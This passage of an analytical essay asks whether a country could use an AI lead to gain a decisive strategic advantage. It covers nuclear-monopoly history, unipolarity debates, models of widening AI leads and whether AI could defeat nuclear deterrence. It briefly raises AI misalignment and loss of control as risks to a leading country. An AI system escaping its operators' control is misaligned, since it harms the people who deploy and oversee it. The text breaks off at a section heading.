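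There were also moral and political objections to a surprise attack. NSC 68, a major 1950 review of American strategy, rejected one partly because many Americans would find it repugnant, but it also concluded that atomic bombing alone would probably not force the Soviet leadership to surrender. It is hard to tell how much the moral objection would have counted if the military prospects had been better. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons before that enemy became a threat.

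The historian Marc Trachtenberg shows in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that Groves was not alone. Talk of preventive war was surprisingly common, particularly in the Air Force, and it continued after the monopoly ended. Trachtenberg focuses mainly on 1949 to 1954, when officials knew that their nuclear advantage would shrink as the Soviet arsenal grew, and he argues that this affected their decisions. They were cautious early in the Korean War, when they thought the United States was weak, and readier to escalate by 1953, after a huge build-up. Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that year about whether to start a war at the best moment.

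The monopoly did not make Stalin noticeably more obliging either. He blockaded the western sectors of Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. Meanwhile Soviet scientists were building one, with help from spies inside the American project, and they tested it on 29 August 1949. In July the CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most likely by mid-1953.

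The United States had a nuclear monopoly but never a decisive strategic advantage. By the time its stockpile was growing fast enough to make a decisive blow plausible, the monopoly had ended. The United States also badly misjudged how long the monopoly would last, so a plan to act at the last safe moment would have come too late. The case is weak evidence about what happens when rivals cannot hit back, because the Soviet Union could. It does show that a country can gain a striking technological lead without removing its rival's ability to do harm, and that removing that ability takes production as well as invention.

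### American primacy after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States far ahead of every other country. Its budget for military research and development alone came to 80% of China's total military spending, according to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*. Balance-of-power theorists expected other countries to try to counter it. Waltz wrote in 2000 that the situation was "unnatural", and the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that all of French foreign policy aimed at a world with several centers of power.

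No military alliance formed against the United States. Some scholars argued that states were instead "soft balancing", using diplomacy and other mild measures to restrain it. Critics cited by Kaufman and colleagues reply that this is just a new name for ordinary diplomatic friction. The critics seem to be right, because if balancing includes every disagreement with Washington, the theory that states balance against a dominant power becomes impossible to refute.

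Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) explained why no state tried to match American power after the Cold War. The United States led in military, economic and technological power, and by so much that challenging it looked hopeless. Other states could combine, but coalitions are hard to form and hold together, and several allies are not equivalent to one great power with the same total strength. Geography also favoured the United States, which is an ocean away from the other major powers. Those powers are close to each other, so a country that armed itself to challenge Washington would frighten its neighbours first. Wohlforth thought the arrangement would be durable and peaceful, because it ended the competition for first place that had caused the worst wars.

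The political scientist Nuno Monteiro disagreed that a world with one dominant power is peaceful. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), he pointed out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War, or 59% of the time. By his count, great powers had spent 18% of their years at war before 1945, when there were several of them, and 16% during the Cold War.

Monteiro's explanation concerns weak states. During the Cold War, a small country that quarrelled with one superpower could seek protection from the other. When there is only one superpower, a country that refuses to accommodate it has no one to turn to. Monteiro calls this extreme self-help. Such a state has a strong reason to get nuclear weapons, the one thing that could deter a superpower it cannot defeat. The superpower then has a reason to attack before the weak state gets them. If the superpower withdraws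 from a region, it avoids these wars, but the local states may fight each other. Monteiro later argued in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that the United States could preserve its military lead only by staying engaged abroad and accommodating China's economic growth, and that this strategy would involve the country in frequent wars.

Events since 1991 fit the argument fairly well. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, partly to end a suspected weapons programme that did not exist. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that year, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew its ruler in 2011. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the United States has not invaded it. Other factors, such as North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul, also discourage an attack, but a government could easily conclude from these cases that it would be safer with nuclear weapons than without them.

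Monteiro's percentages need some care. When there is only one great power, his figure for "great powers" is one country's record, which might have been different under another American president. He also counts a year of bombing Serbia the same as a year of the First World War. Wohlforth and Monteiro may both be right, since dominance may have made war between great powers less likely and small wars more common. None of the small wars threatened the survival of the United States, but they gave weak states a reason to acquire nuclear weapons, the only weapons that could. American primacy has therefore produced a mild version of the backfire in Kissinger's maxim.

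Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads throughout, and China had a smaller arsenal, so neither theory was tested on rivals that could not retaliate. These arsenals may explain the lack of balancing more simply than any of Wohlforth's reasons, but that explanation would no longer hold if an AI lead threatened them.

Scholars also disagree about whether this period is over. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in 2023 that the world was still neither bipolar nor multipolar. In a reply on the Cato Institute's website, Joshua Shifrinson agreed that the United States was still the strongest country, but thought Brooks and Wohlforth's own measures of power showed that unipolarity had ended.

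### How far these cases can be stretched

A handful of cases cannot establish a general law, especially when they differ as much as bronze-age infantry and atomic bombs. But they suggest that rivals do not reliably stop a state from becoming dominant, and do not always try.

None of these powers controlled the whole world, so they provide little direct evidence about a singleton. China's emperors claimed to rule "all under Heaven", but nomads from the northern steppe raided their territory for centuries. A dominant power with outsiders on its borders has to keep paying for armies, and those armies may turn on it. A singleton would avoid this expense, but it would also have no outside enemy, which can give subjects a reason to put up with their rulers.

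China has the longest record, and it is not encouraging about internal safety. The American Interest counts China as unified only when one government had a monopoly of force across the territory Qin held in 214 BC. By that strict standard, China was unified for 42% of the time between 221 BC and 2000. Civil wars, rebellions and regional armies account for much of the rest. The Sui dynasty reunited the country in 589 and collapsed in 618, partly because of its enormous campaigns against Koguryo, a kingdom in Manchuria and northern Korea that could not have conquered China.

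## How a lead in AI could become too large to challenge

The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and owning atomic bombs did not help American scientists invent better ones. AI could be different, because AI systems can do AI research. A country with better AI might improve it faster than its rivals improve theirs, or use it to grow richer and then build more AI hardware. If either process were strong enough, a lead of a few months could widen until no rival or coalition could challenge it.

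### An intelligence explosion

The fastest proposed route is an intelligence explosion. A leading project builds AI that can do most of its researchers' work and runs a great many copies. The copies find better algorithms, which make the next generation of AI better at research. At first this needs no new factories, because better software gets more out of the chips the project already has.

The faster AI software improves, the greater the advantage a short lead would give. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, cites an estimate that software improvements have recently had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. Automating AI research might cut that to one or two months. At the current pace, a project six months ahead has software twice as efficient as its rival's. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same six-month lead would make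 its software eight times as efficient, and at one month, 64 times.

An intelligence explosion might also run out of easy improvements. If it levelled off after a year or two, the followers' software would catch up, and the leader's only remaining advantage would be whatever it had built or seized in the meantime.

### Whether gradual progress would be enough

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one competitor could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress is spread across several, as industrial progress was and as many people expect. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily defeat those built 30 years earlier. Kokotajlo inferred that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. If AI progress were like the Industrial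 Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would have the same effect, and leads of that size are common in technology.

To keep such a lead, a project would have to hoard its discoveries while still using everyone else's. Kokotajlo thought this was feasible because investors already support AI companies that lose money for years, and because a tenfold speedup in research would not make spies and leakers 10 times faster. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if progress was gradual.

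Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A leader that is 300 ideas ahead has a three-year lead if its rival gains 100 ideas a year, but a lead of less than four months if the rival gains 1,000. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of their acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, which represents publicly available research, the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

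This correction makes the leader's share of world research more important than the length of its lead. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a rapid but gradual transition would probably gain a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano, whose picture of gradual progress was Kokotajlo's starting point, accepted that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

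### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could come to produce nearly everything. Davidson calls the piece speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative size stays the same. Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can, would make growth speed up. With AGI and capable robots, a country could use its output to manufacture more workers, which it cannot do today. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

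A simple equation for this kind of growth is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start. An economy that follows it grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so the larger one grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and the follower with 40%, and set k at 1/600. The leader then grows at 10% a year to begin with and the follower at 6.7%.

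| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth. Those limits may be a long way off. Davidson thinks an economy with very advanced technology could plausibly double in weeks.

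Countries that trade freely grow as one large economy, so if the other countries traded among themselves, a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States now has a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

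No country is self-sufficient. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to reinvent much, including the chipmaking machines built by the Dutch company ASML. But if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what was left. It could threaten a break to get trade terms that preserved its lead, or it could separate gradually.

Members of the winning group also have reason to distrust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer that nobody start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away. The first reply seems weak because victorious coalitions have often fallen out, but the second is reasonable.

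Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader fairly convincing. Much of the value of American AI would come from combining it with factories, workers and raw materials that are mostly in other countries. For example, an American AI system might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots in German factories, leaving Germany with the robots. American companies would compete to sell this kind of help. To stop them, the government would have to accept lower national income now in return for a larger share of the world's income later. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The most likely form of this effort is an American-led bloc extending existing export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in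 the leading country might also try.

This weakens the main attraction of the economic route, which is that a leader who grew rich by selling useful things might never provoke a coalition, since Walt found that states balance against threats and not simply against power. Those sales would spread the technology. If the leader withheld it instead, it would reveal its intentions, and its rivals would have time to respond.

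Davidson also considers space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would dominate economically. But this control would only entrench a country that was already dominant, unless a modest lead on Earth were enough to claim nearly all of the solar system's resources.

### A model of when leads widen

In a RAND report, Sytsma tries to specify when followers can catch up by copying and when the leader stays ahead. Sytsma introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance. Such a leader would be enormously rich, but Sytsma does not claim that it could coerce anyone.

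The model has a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc, and it assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely. It tracks three gaps between them. T is how much better the leader's technology is, D is how much more widely it uses AI across its economy, and H is how much more hardware it has for running AI. There is also an income gap, Y. All four are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. With simpler letters than Sytsma's, the equations are:

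- Yearly change in T = s₁ + aT + bD\*
- Yearly change in D = s₂ + cT + dD − k × max(D − H, 0)
- Yearly change in H = s₃ + mY + eH

The s terms are the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. The self-feedbacks are a, d and e. If a is negative, the technology gap tends to close because the follower copies the leader. If a is positive, better AI speeds up AI progress, as in an intelligence explosion. The cross-feedbacks are b, the amount the leader learns by using AI widely, and c, the extent to which better AI leads to wider use. The share of the income advantage that becomes extra hardware is m. The term with k slows the spread of AI when hardware runs short. D\*, the smaller of D and H, is the use of AI that the hardware permits.

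When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, only the first two equations matter. The gaps close if

a + d < 0 and ad > bc.

Suppose both self-feedbacks are −0.2 and both cross-feedbacks are 0.1. The self-feedbacks sum to −0.4, and ad (0.04) is greater than bc (0.01), so the gaps close. If the cross-feedbacks are 0.3 instead, bc rises to 0.09 and the gaps widen. When T and D are equal, copying reduces each gap by a fifth of its size every year. In the first case, the other gap adds back a tenth, so each gap shrinks by about 10% a year. In the second, it adds back three-tenths, so each gap grows by about 10% a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, a leader in the second case whose technology starts out twice as good as its rival's would have technology four times as good after seven years and 16 times as good after 14.

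Using AI produces experience that improves it, and people find more uses for better AI. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. It can widen a leader's advantage even if the follower keeps copying.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader but may not let the follower catch up. The leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use them to run more AI, learn from that, and earn still more. If investment responds quickly to income, the main condition for the gaps to close becomes a(e + m) > bm. With a and e at −0.2 and m at 0.1, the left side is 0.02. The gaps close if b is 0.1, because the right side is then 0.01, but they widen if b is 0.3, because the right side is then 0.03.

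These conditions don't depend on the size of the head start, so in the model a one-week lead eventually ends the same way as a ten-year lead, though it takes longer. This is hard to believe, and it happens because the model keeps every feedback constant however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some leads that grow without limit in the model would settle at a large but finite size.

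### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered four lengths of head start, with investment responding either quickly or slowly. The table gives the share of runs in which the gaps tended to close, and the share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

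| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

With a hundredfold income gap, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income every year. In the remaining runs, the gaps were widening but had not reached a hundredfold, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

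Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing AI progress (a > 0). Another 80 got there mainly by reinvesting in hardware, and two through the development flywheel alone. Sytsma's own short summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and about 14.5 years without it, although some runs with it took only three.

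These percentages are shares of assumed values, not probabilities that anything will happen. Sytsma drew *a* evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws should be positive. A positive *a* prevents the gaps from closing for every combination of values in Sytsma's ranges, so the model was bound to produce widening gaps in well over half of its runs. With a range of −0.30 to 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

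The same arithmetic implies that roughly 2,500 runs had self-reinforcing progress, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (between 5 and 6%). Sytsma emphasises that a decisive economic advantage does not require an intelligence explosion. That is true in the model, but without one, a hundredfold gap, the most extreme outcome, is rare, even though the cross-feedbacks can be very strong.

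The top of the range for a is also a guess. Sytsma got it by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that the follower cannot access a quarter of the speed-up. The result, about 0.5, is a fixed amount by which the leader would pull ahead each year, but the model uses it as a feedback, so the gap grows in proportion to its own size. At 0.5, technology that was 10% better would become 100 times better in less than eight years, even without the other feedbacks. The model may therefore exaggerate how explosive the leader's progress would be.

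### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma also reran the hundredfold cases with the follower fighting back once the leader was five times as rich. In the stronger of two strategies, which the report calls full-stack denial, the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware supply. In the other, the follower limits the spread of the leader's AI in other countries.

| Follower's strategy, at full strength | Averted with self-reinforcing progress | Averted without it |
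|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Limiting the leader's spread abroad | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial usually fails against self-reinforcing progress because it mostly targets the leader's hardware and use of AI, while the lead grows through research. When denial did not prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed it by only about a year on average. Starting earlier raised the success rate to around 25%. Without self-reinforcing progress, full-strength denial usually works because it weakens several sources of the lead at once, although the 92.8% success rate comes from only about 80 runs.

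The follower would therefore have to act before it could be sure the lead would keep growing, for the same reason that a declining state may prefer war now to war later. The model also makes denial look easier than it would be, because it leaves out how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's supply of chips without sabotage, and it treats the attempt as having no downside for the follower.

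The model also leaves out alliances. Other countries could supply the follower, join the denial or side with the leader, and in Davidson's argument much depends on which bloc has more than half of world output. Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, so the model excludes loss of control. Including it could turn some of the leader's fastest victories into disasters for the leader.

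### How technology spreads

Past leads in technology have eroded. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but Kokotajlo writes that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

Some features of AI make it easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods to make its R1 model in January 2025. Companies can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires no spying, because anyone who can buy access to the stronger model can collect its outputs.

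In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) lists three things that have kept Chinese AI companies close behind the American frontier: distillation, Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside it. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models have stayed close, American companies could widen their lead by restricting access to their best models, though they would lose some sales. If Chinese developers are mostly catching up through their own research, these restrictions would have much less effect.

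Secrecy might also become easier. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employees will know the important secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe or recruit. The leader's AI would also be better at stopping cyberattacks. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world, if it had a big enough head start and faced no attack or severe embargo. Such secrecy is plausible for a project's internal research, but products would be much harder to protect because a rival could buy a robot and take it apart.

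### The gap between the United States and China

American and Chinese models are much closer in capability than in the computing power behind them. Parekh estimates that the leading American models are three to six months ahead and shows the gap growing to nine months as new restrictions take effect. These are one commentator's figures, and a lead in months is hard to measure when companies keep their best models private.

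The gap in computing power is easier to observe, because data centres are visible from space. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI, which published the study, estimates in its directory entry *Huawei Horinger* that the site's computing power is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will rise to 141,000 in early 2028.

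According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia, and its total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller. American export controls are a major cause of this gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, an essential component, to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

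China can use foreign chips as well as its own. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets around US sanctions through clouds"), reports an estimate that Chinese users will have remote access to foreign computing power equal to a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site. This access may not last, because Parekh reports that in November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved against rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation at the same time.

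American policy could also narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. China also has an advantage in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of power generation that could help it catch up. But data centres need chips as well as power, so for now the electricity probably doesn't make up for the shortage of chips.

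In the terms of Sytsma's model, the technology gap is small and the hardware gap is large. DeepSeek's success shows that a follower can copy models cheaply, but as Sytsma points out, that does not close the gap in hardware or in the use of AI across the economy. If AI progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers, the country with more chips could turn its hardware lead into a lead in technology. These measurements cannot establish whether that has begun, because they show the size of each gap but not how strongly it widens the others.

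### Turning capability into power

A country with a large lead in AI would still have to put it to use. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The AI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes thinks turning AGI into an advantage in this way could sometimes prove unworkable.

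The report identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. influence over the world's information
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. downstream political effects

The fourth would probably hurt the country that deployed AGI first and most widely, and the fifth could too if AGI put many people out of work. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on American society. A country could therefore lose power because it leads in AI, which cannot happen in a model where better technology always raises income.

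Stokes also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. China would presumably do the same, so whichever country builds AGI first should expect determined espionage as soon as its rival believes it has done so. However, CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive as a discrete or observable event, in which case neither government would know for certain which was ahead.

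Turning wealth into military power can be slow, as American production of atomic bombs was after 1945. AI might shorten such delays by designing weapons and running factories, although it would still need materials, machines and physical tests. Wealth alone would not protect a leader from a nuclear-armed rival, since a country with a hundredth of its income could still destroy its cities.

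## Whether an AI advantage could overcome nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to absolute security because they can protect even a country that is neither rich nor advanced. The country needs only a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. When two countries both have this capability, a nuclear attack by either on the other would be suicidal, a condition known as mutual assured destruction.

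In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the relative size of armies and economies matters much less than it used to. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal, but this has not given it any noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons.

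Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, in which size and skill matter. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

Deterrence protects only what a country might plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect a country with a large AI lead to win proxy wars much more easily. If deterrence holds, the loser of the AI race would therefore lose much of its influence abroad but could still defend its own territory. The winner would be extremely powerful but would not have absolute security.

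### Three ways a deterrent could fail

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability. A country could destroy the rival's weapons before the rival can use them, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or intercept its missiles.

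A splendid first strike would destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. Missile silos are easy to find but hard to destroy, while submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly by hiding. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sensors and by searching far more satellite data than human analysts can. But the oceans are vast and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. On land, a country can protect its mobile missiles by covering roads with netting or building decoys, neither of which requires advanced AI.

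The effect of AI on command networks is the hardest to assess. AI may greatly improve cyberattacks, but it may also improve cyberdefence. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have planned for the loss of their networks. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister to open if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack might therefore only delay retaliation, although even a delay could give the attacker time to find more weapons.

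Land-based missiles are difficult to intercept because they arrive in only about 30 minutes, travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and can release decoys that cost less than the interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other means of delivery, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

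### The arithmetic of completeness

Destroying 99% of the targets would be a great success in a conventional attack, but could be a disaster for the attacker if the target were a nuclear arsenal. Suppose the rival has 100 targets, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
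|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each target would probably still miss at least one. The surviving target might be a submarine, which could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Missile defence makes it easier to escape retaliation because the first strike no longer has to destroy every target. If each surviving target could launch only one warhead, and interceptors stopped 90% of those, the chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 37% to 90%, or to 99% if interceptors stopped 99%. A good first strike combined with a good defence is therefore more plausible than a perfect version of either, though a surviving submarine or a large number of decoys would make the odds much worse.

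The calculation also changes if a single failure can affect many weapons. If there is a 5% chance that decoys have fooled the system tracking all of the rival's mobile launchers, the attacker's chance of complete success cannot exceed 95%, however accurate its missiles are. But shared weaknesses can also help the attacker. If all 100 weapons depended on one command network, and a cyberattack had a 99% chance of disabling it, the chance of stopping every weapon would be 99% instead of 37%. In the remaining 1% of cases, all 100 would still work. Such shared weaknesses are a good reason for a country to have several kinds of nuclear forces and several ways of giving them orders.

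### What the attacker would have to believe

A government has to decide whether to attack before it knows the result, so its confidence matters as much as the true odds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for a first strike. Let V be the value of disarming the rival, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, I the cost of trying, and π the attacker's estimate of its chance of success. The attack is worthwhile if

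V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If the losses from the attempt itself are negligible, an attacker with a 37% chance of success needs a prize worth 1.7 times the damage it would suffer from retaliation. With a 99% chance, the prize needs to be worth only about 1% of that damage. But suppose the 99% figure comes from an AI system, and the attacker's leaders think there is a one-in-five chance that the system is badly wrong and the attack would fail. Their estimate falls to 79%, and the prize has to be worth 26% of the damage, which is a great deal if retaliation would destroy several large cities.

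The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it says the loser has no credible second strike because the winner dominates in every domain. That claim assumes the winner's AI can overcome nuclear deterrence, which is the point in dispute.

Leaders would struggle to dispel their doubts about a disarming strike, because no one can rehearse one on the real targets. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system was 100% certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not risk the country on it. A president might also trust a system that was wrong, and the risk of missing some weapons deters only governments that take it seriously.

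Experts also disagree about how much damage is enough to deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), a study from NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, reports that some argue even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. Winter-Levy says most academics think that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. The rival view, known as damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, AI could give a country significant leverage well before it made a splendid first strike possible.

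### How vulnerable arsenals already are

The argument that technology is eroding nuclear deterrence predates the current concern about AGI. In International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy and sensors were making attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, known as counterforce attacks, much more effective. They estimated that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo had risen from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% by 2017. Greater accuracy also allows an attacker to use smaller weapons that kill fewer civilians, and arms reductions had left fewer targets to destroy. Lieber and Press thought that countries could still protect their arsenals, but that weaker countries with small arsenals would struggle to do so.

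They first warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that they renewed the warning 17 years later. No nuclear power tried to disarm another in the meantime. This doesn't refute them, since they were describing a capability and not predicting its use, but it suggests governments want far better odds than improving accuracy can give them.

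China's arsenal may be more vulnerable than its size suggests. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, models an American first strike on China's land-based missiles. It finds that China should not currently expect any of its silos to survive. In the 2030s, even a much larger mobile force on high alert might be left with fewer than 30 working warheads. The paper still concludes that the United States would be unwise to try such a strike, partly because it would have to keep about half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. Thirty warheads could also devastate American cities, although supporters of missile defence hope that future systems could stop an attack of that size. China has complained that one such system, the planned American Golden Dome, shows that the United States is seeking "absolute security".

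These estimates don't depend on a breakthrough in AI, so overcoming China's deterrent might require less from AI than the general arguments about deterrence imply. But even a successful campaign can leave many launchers intact. In 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran had fired 150 missiles in its first two waves, and its next waves had only tens. This was a great success against conventional missiles, but the same result would have been a catastrophe for Israel if the missiles had been nuclear.

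### The case that deterrence would hold

Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to make a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence reliable. Fearon starts with what AI could not do, because if we assume it can do anything the laws of physics allow, we can invent endless threats and have no way to plan for them. If a general chose a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI could know the plan before the order went out, because it would lack the necessary information. For similar reasons, it could not reliably predict the outcome of an attack that depended on thousands of uncertain steps.

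Fearon also expects rivals to respond. They could better isolate their command systems from outside networks, add decoys, or keep their weapons in new places. If AI made it possible to track submarines in the oceans, for example, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. Fearon admits to having no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most urgent problems.

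Edward Geist of RAND makes the stronger claim that no computer could combine sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike. Winter-Levy is not sure about going that far. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* makes the more modest argument that AI can help the side that is hiding as well as the side searching for it. AI could put fake images into an enemy's satellite data, or control underwater drones that imitate submarines. Any lead in this contest might be brief and hard to measure, and that uncertainty could discourage a first strike.

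The argument about missing information seems stronger to me than the argument about countermeasures, because superintelligence cannot use information it has no way to obtain. Countermeasures work only if the rival notices the danger and acts in time, and the quest for absolute security depends partly on whether it does. Rendall and colleagues are also more cautious about predicting what superintelligence could do. They suggest that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

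### The case that a wide lead would erode it

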